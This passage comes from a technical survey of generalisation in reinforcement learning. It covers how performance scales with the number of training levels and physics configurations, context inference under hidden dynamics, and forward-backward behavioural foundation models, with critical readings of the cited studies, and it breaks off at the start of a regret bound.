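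In newer environments, generating levels takes so little compute that researchers often don't test how performance changes with the number of training levels. XLand-MiniGrid builds tasks by combining rules and goals, and *XLand-100B* (2024) describes the environment's four standard benchmarks as containing one million unique tasks each. In the survival game Craftax, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) includes a baseline that plays a new world in every episode, and tests all its agents on 1,024 held-out worlds. Such experiments avoid most overfitting to particular worlds, but they cannot show how few worlds would have been enough.

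### Super Mario with three different rewards

Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained PPO agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 generated Super Mario levels and tested them on 1,000 others. The "runner" earned rewards only for progress and for finishing. The "killer" also earned rewards for defeating enemies, and the "collector" for coins and power-ups. The table gives the percentage of new levels won.

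| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

After 10,000 levels, the runner stopped improving and the killer got worse, while the collector was still improving at 50,000. All three had the same levels, network and training settings, so the difference came from the reward alone. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer had too little practice on each level. Every agent trained for the same total number of steps, so with 50,000 levels it got a fifth as much practice per level as with 10,000. Fighting enemies is riskier than avoiding them and may take longer to learn. Arimura and colleagues did not test this explanation by training the killer for more steps.

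The percentages also overstate how reliably the agents win, because a level counts as won if any of ten attempts succeeds. An agent with a 10% chance of winning each attempt at every level would score 65%, about the same as the runner's best result.

### Small grids and dungeons

MiniGrid is a set of simple grid worlds in which the agent opens doors, moves objects and finds a target, and sees a 7 × 7 patch of symbols. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) found that 1,000 training levels were enough for similar scores on training and new levels in four MiniGrid tasks. Two Procgen games, Ninja and Climber, needed over 10,000. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variability of Procgen levels. The training also differed, which makes the comparison less reliable. The MiniGrid agents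 used a different training method and 10 to 20 million steps, while the Procgen curves come from the original Procgen study, which used 200 million.

Their main experiments gave agents recorded demonstrations to imitate. In MiniGrid, between 2 and 20 demonstrations, each from a different level, could be enough to get an agent started before it learned the task by reinforcement learning. That later training used 10,000 levels, so the demonstrations did not reduce the number of levels required. Agents that only imitated recordings from 70 to 300 levels did poorly across the full range. In Procgen, demonstrations from more varied levels helped more than better demonstrations did.

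The number of layouts needed can also depend on how the agent makes decisions. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 1, 5, 25, 50 or 100 grids of 12 × 12 squares, or on a new grid in every episode. Each square had a 40% chance of containing lava in the training grids, and the chance ranged from 25% to 55% in the test grids. One agent, Skipper, proposes intermediate points on the way to the goal and plans a route through them. A comparison agent had a similar network but chose each move without planning.

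After training on 50 grids, the agent without planning did well on those grids and badly on new ones. It matched Skipper, which plans, only when it trained on a new grid in every episode. Both agents improved as the number of grids grew, but Skipper needed fewer to reach a given success rate. The results average 20 runs per setting, which makes them more reliable than most sweeps. Planning does not guarantee this advantage. Director, another planning agent, performed well when trained on a single grid but got worse as the number of training grids increased.

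When an agent trains on very few layouts, longer training can make it perform worse on new ones. Kanagawa and Kaneko's Rogue-Gym is a dungeon game in which the player collects gold and looks for the stairs down, and a random seed determines the layout of each floor. With 10 training dungeons, most methods at first did better than random play on 1,000 new dungeons but ended up worse than random. With 40 dungeons, the score of standard PPO with a large network no longer declined during training. The best method, PPO with a penalty on large weights, was still gaining from additional dungeons at 40, so the experiment ended well before any plateau.

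### Robots and houses

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a simulated wheeled robot to cross a 10-metre obstacle course using a laser scanner. They used 5, 10, 50, 100 or 250 courses for training and 50 others for testing. Success on new courses rose from 43% with 5 training courses to 65% with 50 and 74% with 250. Success on the training courses stayed at about 80%, so the gap with 250 courses was about 5 points.

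Training on more than 50 courses brought slower gains in simulation but still helped on a physical robot. The policy trained on 50 courses succeeded in 2 of 9 real-world trials, and the one trained on 250 succeeded in all 9. Nine trials are few, but the result suggests that a small gain in simulation can correspond to a larger one in the real world.

Xu and colleagues also tried training on 50 courses with a method that treats avoiding collisions as a separate constraint. It reached 74% on new courses, the same as standard training on 250 courses. In the real-world trials it succeeded 6 times out of 9, better than standard training on 50 courses but worse than on 250.

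*ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) introduced a generator of furnished houses with up to ten rooms for training household robots. It compared agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 houses and found that more houses helped, with signs that going beyond 10,000 would help further. Generating all 10,000 took one hour on a workstation with four graphics processors, whereas an earlier simulator offered 120 scenes that artists designed by hand. Since houses can be generated this quickly, there is little reason to stop adding them when performance first appears to level off, although training on them still takes time.

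### The sweeps side by side

The gap in the last column is the one at the largest training set, unless the entry gives another number.

| Domain | What varies | Values of N | Where gains shrank | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, deeper network | Platforms, obstacles, enemies | 100 to 16,000 | After about 4,000 | 0.3 points |
| CoinRun, small network | Same | 100 to 16,000 | Still rising at 16,000 | 1.7 points |
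| RandomMazes | Walls and maze size | 1,000 to 256,000 | After about 64,000 | None |
| CoinRun-Platforms | Platforms, coins, monsters | 100 to 409,600 | Still rising at 409,600 | None |
| Procgen, 16 games | Layouts, artwork, objects, timing | 100 to 100,000 | Differs by game | Closing it took up to 10,000 levels |
| Super Mario | Level layout, enemies, coins | 100 to 50,000 | Runner after 10,000; killer fell after 10,000; collector still rising | Not reported |
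| MiniGrid, four tasks | Rooms, objects, starting position | A range including 1,000 | About 1,000 | Small at 1,000 |
| Lava grids, no planning | Position of lava | 1 to 100, or a new grid each episode | Still rising at 100 | Wide at 50 |
| Rogue-Gym | Rooms and passages | 10, 20, 40 | Still rising at 40 | Wide at 10 |
| Robot obstacle courses | Position of obstacles | 5 to 250 | Slower after 50 | About 5 points |
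| Furnished houses | Rooms, furniture, lighting | 10 to 10,000 | Still rising at 10,000 | Not reported |

### Why the thresholds differ so much

Part of the spread comes from the criterion used. In CoinRun-Platforms, the gap between training and test performance closed at about 25,600 levels, but test performance had not levelled off by 409,600. On the robot courses, test success was rising more slowly after 50 courses, but the gap was still open at 250. The choice of criterion can therefore change the answer more than sixteenfold in CoinRun-Platforms and more than fivefold on the robot courses.

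The tasks also differ in how much of what an agent learns from one layout applies to others. The robot on the obstacle course mostly reacts to what is near it, and a single course contains many arrangements of nearby obstacles, so a few hundred courses can provide thousands of useful examples. In a maze, moving one wall can change the whole route, so a remembered route is of little use elsewhere and the agent has to learn how to search. The comparison between CoinRun and RandomMazes supports this explanation, because both agents trained for 256 million steps with nearly the same network, though the maze agent also had a memory.

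As with other generated levels, the number of possible layouts is a poor guide to how many an agent needs to train on. A grid of 5 × 5 junctions allows 557,568,000 different mazes without loops, and most of the mazes in these experiments were larger, yet training on 128,000 was enough for an agent to solve 99% of new ones. The threshold is the number of layouts at which a general method starts to earn more reward in training than memorised routes. It depends on the agent as well as the maze, which is why the deeper network in CoinRun and the planner in the lava grids both did better than the agents they were compared with on the same number of layouts.

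The number of layouts an agent needs also depends on what it sees. MiniGrid gives the agent a small grid of symbols in which a door always has the same code. Procgen gives it a colour image whose backgrounds and artwork change between levels, so the agent must also learn which visual differences to ignore. This probably explains some of the tenfold difference that Andres and colleagues found, though nobody has used the same training method on symbolic and image versions of the same task.

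A curve can also flatten because training reaches a limit. Xu and colleagues made sure that every obstacle course was solvable, yet no method succeeded on all the training courses. If an agent levels off at 80% success on its training courses, closing the gap between training and new courses would raise its success on new courses only to about 80%. Stalled optimisation and the choice of which levels to replay can both change this limit.

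With a fixed number of training steps, the agent gets less practice on each layout as N grows. In CoinRun-Platforms, 2 billion steps over 409,600 levels is fewer than 5,000 steps per level, or about five maximum-length attempts. The Super Mario killer's peak at 10,000 levels could therefore move to a larger N with longer training.

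## Varied physics: more configurations help only if the agent can tell them apart

An agent in a maze can see the walls around it, so a new layout mostly tests whether it has learned to read layouts. But a single observation does not reveal a new mass, friction value or motor fault. Researchers usually prepare agents for such changes with domain randomisation, drawing the simulator's physical parameters at random for each training episode so that one policy might cope with all of them. If the best action depends on a parameter that the agent can neither see nor infer, one policy cannot choose it for every value, however many draws it trains on.

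### A motor that may be wired backwards

Consider a robot on a line. At each step it sends the command a = +1 or a = −1, and its position x changes to

x' = x + c·a

where c is +1 if the motor is wired normally and −1 if the wires are swapped. Both wirings are equally likely, and c stays the same throughout an episode. The robot starts at 0 and succeeds if it reaches position 5 within seven steps. It sees only x.

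A robot that always sends +1 succeeds with normal wiring and drives away from the goal with swapped wires. If the robot sees only x, choosing commands at random cannot raise its average success rate above 50%. Seven steps leave room for only one step in the wrong direction, so to succeed under normal wiring, the robot's first commands at positions 0 to 4 must include at least four +1s. Under swapped wiring, they must include at least four −1s. The robot draws these commands in the same way under both wirings, and five commands cannot include four of each kind. The two success probabilities therefore add up to at most 1.

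If the robot's mass also varies and the robot trains on 10,000 combinations of mass and wiring, the ceiling is still 50%. The generalisation gap is about zero, as it was for the robot that always leaned left. Poor coverage, by contrast, leaves a high training return and a wide gap.

A robot that remembers one step always succeeds. It sends +1 and checks its position. If it is at 1, it keeps sending +1. If it is at −1, it switches to sending −1 and reaches 5 on the seventh step. That single transition changes its belief that the wiring is normal from 0.5 to either 1 or 0. With a noisy motor it would need several transitions, and if the wiring could change during the episode, it would have to keep checking.

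Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, call this situation actuator inversion and prove a general version of the limit. Let π be any policy that sees only the state, and let −π be the same policy with every command reversed. Swapping the wires has the same effect as reversing the commands, so the return of π under swapped wiring, J₋(π), equals the return of −π under normal wiring, J₊(−π). Suppose that J₊(π) and J₊(−π) never add up to more than 2Δ. Then

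average return of π = ½ [J₊(π) + J₋(π)] = ½ [J₊(π) + J₊(−π)] ≤ Δ

In the example, Δ is 0.5. The number of training configurations does not appear in the bound. The assumption needs checking for each task, and it does not always give a useful limit. For instance, if the robot only had to get five steps away from its start in either direction, always sending +1 would work under both wirings. The bound also does not cover agents with memory.

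Benad and colleagues call a set of configurations overlapping if a single policy that depends only on the state can get arbitrarily close to the best return in each of them. Configurations that differ slightly in mass often overlap, while those that differ by swapped wires usually do not.

### Four ways to supply the configuration

The most direct way to let the agent tell configurations apart is to measure the configuration and feed it to the policy as an extra input. The network must still combine it with the state correctly. In the example, the best command is the direction of the goal multiplied by c. A standard network adds up weighted inputs and bends the result at certain points, so it can only approximate a product of two continuous inputs by joining many flat pieces. A hypernetwork avoids this problem. It is a second network that takes the configuration as input and outputs some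 of the first network's weights, so the configuration multiplies the state's features directly. If c has only two values, a standard network can learn to switch between two behaviours. Benad and colleagues argue that the difference between the two designs matters most when c is a noisy estimate, because a small error near a switching point can then reverse the command.

When no sensor is available, a context encoder can estimate the configuration from recent experience. In *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020) use an encoder to compress the last five or ten actions, and the change in state that followed each one, into ten numbers. A second network uses these numbers, with the current state and action, to predict the next state. Both networks train on the prediction errors, so the encoder learns to keep whatever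 distinguishes one set of dynamics from another. The ten numbers must also help a third network predict the current state from the next one, which discourages the encoder from specialising in the forward dynamics of the training configurations. To act, the agent simulates many action sequences in the learned model and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward.

An encoder can also learn from a teacher that knows the true configuration. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a method for legged robots, first trains a policy that receives a compressed version of the true configuration, then trains an encoder to reproduce that compressed version from the robot's recent history. After training, the policy uses the encoder's output instead of the true configuration. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, train the policy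 and the encoder at the same time, so they don't have to choose a finished teacher before training the encoder.

RL², one of the methods that Packer and colleagues tested, gives the agent a recurrent memory that it can use to identify the configuration. The network receives the current state, the previous action and reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its memory carries over between several episodes in the same configuration. The network has no separate training objective for identifying the configuration, so it learns to do so only if this raises the return.

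An in-context world model keeps the recorded transitions instead of compressing them into one estimate. *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives its model up to 256 transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image. For each prediction, the model uses attention to weight the stored transitions by their relevance to the current image and action. A planner then uses the predictions to choose actions. The model's parameters stay frozen, so only the recorded transitions change between environments.

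### Memory against plain randomisation

Benad and colleagues built simulated control tasks to compare most of these options. Some tasks vary only quantities such as gravity or friction, and others include reversed or swapped controls. Each agent trained on 20 configurations and was then tested on 20 new ones inside the training range and 20 outside it. The table gives the average return over all three sets, scaled so that 1 is roughly the best achievable.

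| Agent | Overlapping tasks | Non-overlapping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state only | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Recurrent memory | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Encoder, estimate as an extra input | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Encoder, estimate through a hypernetwork | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| True configuration as an extra input | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| True configuration through a hypernetwork | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Knowing the configuration hardly affects the score in the overlapping tasks but nearly doubles it in the others. This contrast is partly a result of how Benad and colleagues classified the tasks, since they used the performance of state-only agents to do so. The comparison among the informed agents, in which the best encoder beat agents that knew the true configuration, does not have this problem.

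That encoder also retained less information about the configuration than weaker versions did. In a task with varying mass and wiring, it kept the two wirings far apart but largely merged the masses, which require similar behaviour. Choosing the right behaviour can take much less information than the full configuration contains. The belief-based method VariBAD failed on some of these tasks. Benad and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that the hidden variable follows a bell curve, which pulls its estimates towards the middle, where neither wiring's behaviour is correct.

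All these agents trained on 20 configurations, so the study does not show how the curves change with N. Lee and colleagues come closer to showing this by training two models on progressively wider ranges of push force and pole length in CartPole, then testing both outside those ranges. The model with a context encoder improved as the range widened, but the plain model, which predicted the next state from the current state and action alone, did not. The plain model trained on the same additional configurations but could not identify which one it was in, so its predictions had to average over them.

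This result depends on the kind of agent as well as the task. In the same study, a plain PPO agent with no encoder scored 199 out of 200 in CartPole with forces and lengths moderately outside its training range. Balancing the pole only requires pushing in the right direction, while predicting its exact path requires knowing the force of each push. The model-based agent needed to identify the configuration because it planned with such predictions, which PPO does not make.

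An agent given its history does not necessarily use it well. Lee and colleagues also tested a model that received the last ten transitions as extra raw inputs. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run, this model's return on moderately unfamiliar masses and joint damping was 761, compared with 1,027 for the model without history and 1,556 for the model with a separate encoder. Adding the encoder to a stronger model, an ensemble of five networks, raised the return from 2,020 to 7,087.

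### Widening the range

In 2018, Packer and colleagues found that plain agents handled new physics values inside the training range quite well. PPO agents reached the goal in 78% of episodes when they trained and tested on a single configuration, and in 71% when training and test values came from the same random ranges. Their extrapolation score was 48%. A2C, a related algorithm, scored 78%, 77% and 64% on the same measures. The extrapolation score combines three tests, and in two of them the agent had trained on only one configuration, so the score partly reflects a lack of randomised training. Results also varied widely between tasks. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, PPO's success rate fell from 86% on a single configuration to 40% on values from the training range and 10% in the extrapolation tests.

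Recurrent agents did worse than plain ones in that study. RL² combined with A2C succeeded in 46% of the interpolation tests, and with PPO in 30%. They often failed even on a single fixed configuration, where there was nothing to identify, so the problem was training them. The exception was keeping a pendulum upright, where RL² with A2C reached almost 100% inside the range and 82% in the extrapolation tests. Benad and colleagues' newer recurrent agent, Amago, trained reliably enough to score 0.73 on both kinds of task, though it had many more parameters than its competitors.

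A wider range of training physics can make a state-only agent worse. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, both without randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges of mass, damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. One set of tests used masses 15% to 30% above or below the default, with similar shifts in the other parameters. Agents trained on the two widest ranges, which included these values, did not consistently beat those trained on narrower ones. In a task that involves spinning an object with a robotic finger, agents trained on the narrowest range, which varied mass by up to 15%, did well on test values outside it.

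Hamed and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off: a wider range covers more test values but makes the learning problem harder and leaves less experience in each part of the range. Another explanation is that the parameters are hidden from the agent. The three algorithms have no memory in their standard form, so a wider range can force them to compromise between behaviours that suit different masses. The study cannot separate the two explanations because it includes no agent that knows or infers the parameters. It also reports only the best of several training runs for each setting, and each result comes from 15 test environments, so small differences between ranges may be noise.

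### Racing unfamiliar cars

Knowing the true configuration can also hurt performance, as Grooten and colleagues found in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, power, weight distribution and other specifications were. Agents trained on the most typical 80%, then raced the remaining 100 or so. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar cars with which each agent completed a lap, averaged over three training runs. SPARC trains the teacher and the history encoder together.

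| Track | Observation only | RMA | SPARC | Knows the specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | 95.2 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| Nürburgring | 81.9 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Catalunya Rallycross | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85.3 |

The agent that knew the specifications was the fastest on all three tracks with cars from the training set. With unfamiliar cars, it completed the fewest laps on two of the three. The test cars were chosen for their unusual specifications, so this agent received input values unlike those it had trained on. An agent that is given the configuration doesn't have to infer it, but its training set also has to cover those extra inputs. An agent that infers the car's behaviour from the last 50 steps can do better if an unusual car still handles like a familiar one.

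The agent that saw only the current observation managed 95% or more on two tracks, so most cars overlap in Benad and colleagues' sense. Identification mattered more on the Nürburgring, which is 25 kilometres long and gives an agent many more chances to crash. In a separate test on HalfCheetah, hidden winds pushed the robot, and the test winds covered twice the range of the training winds. The observation-only agent earned an average return of 5,725, SPARC earned 10,018, and an agent that knew the wind earned 7,821.

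### Learning the rules from a record of moves

An agent can detect swapped wires from one observation, but it needs more to identify richer families of dynamics. Yan and colleagues tested this in MechanismGrid, a grid world with hidden movement rules. One rule rotates the commands by 90 degrees, so "up" moves the agent to the right. Other rules add a constant wind, mirror left and right, or make the agent bounce off walls. The model trained on nine single rules and was tested on ten pairs of rules that it had never seen in combination. It predicted the agent's next position correctly in 31.6% of cases without any recorded transitions from the test environment, and in 69.3% of cases with 256 of them.

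The recordings come from random moves in the test environment before the test begins, so this is not a zero-shot test as Kirk and colleagues define it. Yan and colleagues also changed the recordings to find out what information the model used from them.

| Recorded transitions | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Correct rules, same map | 69.1% | 42.3% |
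| Correct rules, different map | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| One transition repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| Each action paired with another transition's images | 40.2% | 7.4% |

A recording from a different map helped the model as much as one from the same map, so the model was using the rules rather than the map's layout. A single transition helped little because it fits several rule sets. If "up" moves the agent to the right, the commands may be rotated, but only a move into a wall can show whether the agent also bounces off walls. The model predicted worse with a recording made under the wrong rules than with no recording.

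The method also worked outside the training range in a task where the agent steers a mass towards a goal. Training used force multipliers of −3, −2, +2 and +3, where a negative sign reverses the controls. At multipliers of −4 and +4, the model picked the correct next image from 64 candidates 12% of the time on average without recordings and 33% with 256 recorded transitions. The share of goals reached rose from 22% to 48% at −4 and from 10% to 53% at +4.

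Average accuracy can conceal a failure to identify a rule. Yan and colleagues held out of training a rule that blocks horizontal moves in every even-numbered row. With 256 transitions, the model's overall accuracy on this rule rose from 66.8% to 87.3%, but its accuracy on the moves that should have been blocked fell from 52.6% to 0.4%. It often predicted that the agent would pass straight through. Most moves in such a world look normal, which may have led the model to settle on a familiar rule without the barrier. A planner that relied on these predictions would keep attempting blocked moves.

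An agent's ability to identify rules can overfit to the training rules. Yan and colleagues trained larger models on more data and tested them on unseen combinations. In MechanismGrid, the gain in accuracy from 256 transitions grew by 34.5 percentage points between the smallest and largest computing budgets. The improvement in goals reached peaked at 46 points and fell to 27 at the largest budget, as prediction errors rose on unseen pairs but kept falling on the training rules. The training set contained 5,000 maps but only nine rules, and more maps cannot make up for missing rules.

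### Benchmarks that need no identification

Randomising a parameter does not guarantee that an agent has to identify it. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much the configuration θ would add to a prediction of the next state s' if the model already knew the current state s and action a. They call this quantity predictive headroom:

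headroom = average of log [ P(s' | s, a, θ) / P(s' | s, a) ]

The denominator averages over the configurations still plausible given the current state and action. In the wiring example, the first move has a headroom of log 2, or about 0.69, because left and right are equally likely until the robot knows c. Headroom is zero when knowing the configuration would not improve the prediction.

Smirnov and colleagues compared three environments. In Wind, a hidden wind pushes the agent across a grid. In Resistance, each action fails with a hidden probability. In Attractor, a moving point is pulled towards one of four hidden corners. The left column shows how much the configurations differ across a fixed set of states, and the middle column shows how much they differ in the states the agent visits. The right column shows the headroom that remains after accounting for what the current state reveals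 about the configuration.

| Environment | Fixed states | Visited states | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In Resistance, the headroom is low because the configurations barely differ. In Wind and Attractor they differ a lot, but the current state reveals most of the difference. An agent that has drifted to the eastern wall is probably in a westerly wind, and one that is speeding towards a corner is probably attracted to it. A policy without memory can pick up these clues from the agent's position and velocity.

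Resetting the state removes the clues. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent in Wind to a random position every ten steps without changing the wind, headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411. Resetting every two steps raised it to 0.723. In Attractor, moving the point to a new position every ten steps raised headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143, because its velocity still pointed toward the corner. Setting the velocity to zero as well raised it to 0.473.

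In a randomised benchmark, the agent therefore doesn't need to identify the configuration separately if the configurations hardly change what happens, if the current state reveals them, or if the same actions work in all of them. Headroom measures only the first two conditions, because a configuration can change where the robot ends up without changing what it should do. In all three cases, a curve of test return against N can show how well the training set covers the test configurations, but not whether the agent would identify a hidden configuration if it needed to.

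Smirnov and colleagues collected all their data with random actions and trained no policies. A trained policy visits different states and can have a different headroom. The measure is also an average over single steps, so it can be low even when the configuration matters a lot at one rare moment, such as on an icy bend. A more direct check is to train a second agent that knows the configuration and compare it with the plain agent on the training configurations, where coverage is not an issue. If the informed agent scores much higher, the plain agent's plateau comes at least partly from hidden dynamics, and adding more configurations will not remove it.

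## A plateau at about 25 configurations, and the theorem said to predict it

The figure of 25 configurations comes from Bobrin and colleagues, who trained agents without rewards on recordings of movement in different maze layouts. At test time, the agent receives a goal and a recording of random movement in a new layout. Scores on new layouts rose steeply up to about 25 training layouts and barely changed after that. The researchers present this plateau as consistent with a regret bound they prove in the same paper. However, the bound does not imply a plateau, and one of its two terms never decreases as the number of training layouts increases.

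### Learning without rewards

An ordinary agent learns to maximise one reward function. A behavioural foundation model learns from data without rewards, so that it can later produce a policy for any reward function. The models that Bobrin and colleagues build on do this by estimating the successor measure, which is the expected discounted time that a policy π spends in each state s' after taking action a in state s:

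M^π(s, a, s') = sum over t ≥ 0 of γ^t × P(s_{t+1} = s' | s, a, π)

With γ = 0.9, an exit that the robot reaches on its third step, ending the episode, has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. Since M contains no rewards, it can be combined with any reward function r afterwards to give the expected return:

Q(s, a) = sum over s' of r(s') × M^π(s, a, s')

The idea began with finite lists of states, and *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) extended it to continuous ones.

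A table of M for every state, action and policy would be far too large to store. The forward-backward (FB) representation, which *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced, approximates M with two neural networks:

M(s, a, s') ≈ [F(s, a, z) · B(s')] × ρ(s')

F and B each output a list of d numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. F represents where the agent will go, B represents how to reach s', and ρ(s') is how often s' occurs in the data. The task vector z, also a list of d numbers, identifies the policy. Substituting this approximation into the formula for Q gives

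Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z, with z = average over the data of r(s') × B(s')

To handle a new reward function, the agent computes a task vector z by averaging B over a sample of states, weighting each state by its reward. It then takes the action with the highest F · z in each state, without changing any network weights.

If the factorisation is exact, the resulting policies are optimal for every reward function, but this guarantee applies to a single MDP with one set of dynamics. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) points out that training is also circular, because the policy depends on F and F has to predict where that policy leads.

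### Why a wall can look like a door that opens at random

In the maze tasks, the agent sees only its own coordinates. Suppose half of the training layouts have a door directly ahead of a certain square and the other half have a wall. In the pooled data, stepping forward from that square succeeds half of the time. FB learns from single transitions and has no input that identifies the layout, so it treats the obstacle as a door that opens with probability 0.5 on each attempt.

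Suppose the goal lies just behind the obstacle and γ = 0.9. If each push opened the door with probability 0.5, pushing until it opened would be worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.45) = 0.91. A detour that always reaches the goal on the third step is worth 0.81, so the agent pushes. In half of the layouts it pushes against a solid wall until the episode ends, so its true average return is 0.5. Pushing once and taking the detour if that fails would average 0.86, but the agent would have to remember that the first push failed.

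Bobrin and colleagues found this kind of failure when they plotted the values that FB had learned in Four-Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms whose doors and walls move between layouts. The values did not reflect the walls, and the policy tried to walk through them. They also sampled many task vectors at a single square and recorded the best action for each. The best action was the same for most vectors after training on one layout, but it differed between vectors after training on a mixture of layouts, even though the mixture included the test layout. The researchers call this interference.

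### Belief-FB and Rotation-FB

Belief-FB adds a context encoder of the kind described in the previous section, a transformer that takes transitions from one episode and outputs a vector h. It ignores their order, because the position of a wall does not depend on when the robot bumped into it. As in Lee and colleagues' method, the encoder is trained so that a second network can predict the next state using h, which means h has to contain information about the walls. This stage needs neither rewards nor labels for the layout each recording came from.

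F then receives h as an extra input. In the example above, it can learn that the step forward is worth 1 in layouts with a door and 0 in layouts with a wall. B is the same for all layouts because conditioning it on h made performance worse.

Rotation-FB also changes the task vectors used in training. Standard FB draws half of them at random from a sphere and gets the other half by applying B to states in the data. The same vector can therefore come up in every layout and has to represent a good policy in each. Rotation-FB draws the vectors from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere, centred on the direction of h. Vectors for different layouts then tend to lie in different regions, so F can fit the futures in each region with less interference.

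A parameter κ sets how tightly the vectors cluster around h. Scores rose as κ increased, probably because the clusters overlapped at small values. Bobrin and colleagues warn that very large values would leave too little variety among the policies for each layout.

### Scores on new layouts and winds

The main comparison in Four-Rooms used 30 training layouts and 20 unseen ones, with three goals per layout. The score is the share of goals reached. In AntWind, the 16 training winds cover three quarters of the compass and the four test winds lie in the remaining quarter, so the test requires extrapolation. HILP, an earlier method, represents states so that the distance between two of them reflects the number of steps between them.

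| Method | Four-Rooms, training | Four-Rooms, unseen | AntWind, training | AntWind, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.18 | 0.05 | −190 | 250 |
| FB | 0.25 | 0.15 | 390 | 250 |
| HILP | 0.40 | 0.20 | 410 | 410 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 | 0.40 | 680 | 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 | 0.61 | 740 | 640 |

Random play in AntWind varied by 200 points or more between runs, so its two scores there do not differ meaningfully. Rotation-FB lost about 14% of its return in the unseen winds and 28% of its success rate in the unseen layouts. Wind direction is a single smooth factor, while layouts have no such simple order. In a two-dimensional plot, the encoder's outputs lay almost exactly on a circle in the order of the wind directions, including the four unseen ones.

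### The sweep over N

Bobrin and colleagues varied the number of training layouts in Four-Rooms and PointMass, with three training runs per setting, and tested on 20 unseen layouts. Belief-FB and Rotation-FB improved rapidly up to about 25 layouts and by less than 3% after that. The other methods stayed close to random play throughout. The researchers attribute the plateau to the encoder having already encountered all the ways in which layouts vary.

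A simplified version of Four-Rooms makes this explanation plausible. If the walls never move and each of the four walls between rooms has one door in one of four places, there are 256 possible layouts, and 25 random draws would leave about 91% of them unseen. But the probability that all 25 draws miss a particular door position is only (3/4)^25, or less than 0.1%. An encoder that recognised each door separately would therefore almost certainly have been trained on every door position. The real task needs more layouts because its walls also move.

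The gap between training and test scores counts against this explanation. With 30 layouts, past the bend in the curve, Rotation-FB reached 85% of goals in the training layouts and 61% in the new ones. If the training layouts had covered everything that matters, the two figures should be much closer. The agent may have fitted particular combinations of walls and doors instead of learning to treat each wall and door separately, or the recording may not give it enough information about parts of a new layout.

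The position of the bend is also uncertain. The Four-Rooms datasets that the paper lists have 10, 20, 30 and 50 layouts, so "around 25" is an estimate between two measured points, and the flat part of the curve is based on only the points at 30 and 50. A gain of 3% on a score of 0.61 is about 0.02, the same size as the standard deviation between training runs, so three runs are too few to distinguish a flat curve from one that is still rising slowly.

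### How much data each layout gets

In PointMass, Bobrin and colleagues fixed the dataset at a million transitions and varied only the number of layouts, so each layout gets 50,000 transitions when there are 20 layouts and 20,000 when there are 50. Because the total amount of data does not change, the improvement in this task must come from the greater variety of layouts. The levelling off is harder to interpret, because the shrinking amount of data per layout could cancel some of the benefit of more variety.

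The paper's two descriptions of the Four-Rooms data are inconsistent. The text gives 500 episodes of 100 steps for every layout, so the dataset would grow from 500,000 transitions with 10 layouts to 2.5 million with 50. The table of datasets instead lists a million transitions for every number of layouts, with fewer episodes per layout as layouts are added. But when multiplied out, the table's rows give a million transitions only for 10 and 20 layouts, and 750,000 for 30 and 50.

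If the text is right, variety and the amount of data grow together in Four-Rooms, and the curve cannot separate their effects. If the table is right, the design is close to that of PointMass. In either case, too little data per layout is unlikely to explain the plateau in Four-Rooms. An 11 × 11 grid with an outer wall has at most 81 open squares with four moves in each, so a layout has at most 324 combinations of square and move. Moves are deterministic, so one visit to each combination is enough to learn the whole layout, and every dataset in the table has at least 15,000 transitions per layout. Too little data per layout is a more realistic concern in PointMass, where positions are continuous.

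Scores also plateau as the test recording gets longer. Bobrin and colleagues varied its length from 50 to 200 steps in both tasks. Scores were poor below 100 steps, the length of one Four-Rooms episode, and did not improve beyond that. A short recording covers only the squares near the start, so the encoder cannot tell where the more distant doors are. More training layouts cannot supply that information, so a sweep over N with 50-step recordings would probably level off at a lower score. The researchers acknowledge that in more complex environments, random movement may never reach the places that would identify the configuration.

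### The regret bound

The bound applies to any test configuration that satisfies a coverage assumption, with rewards no larger than R in size:

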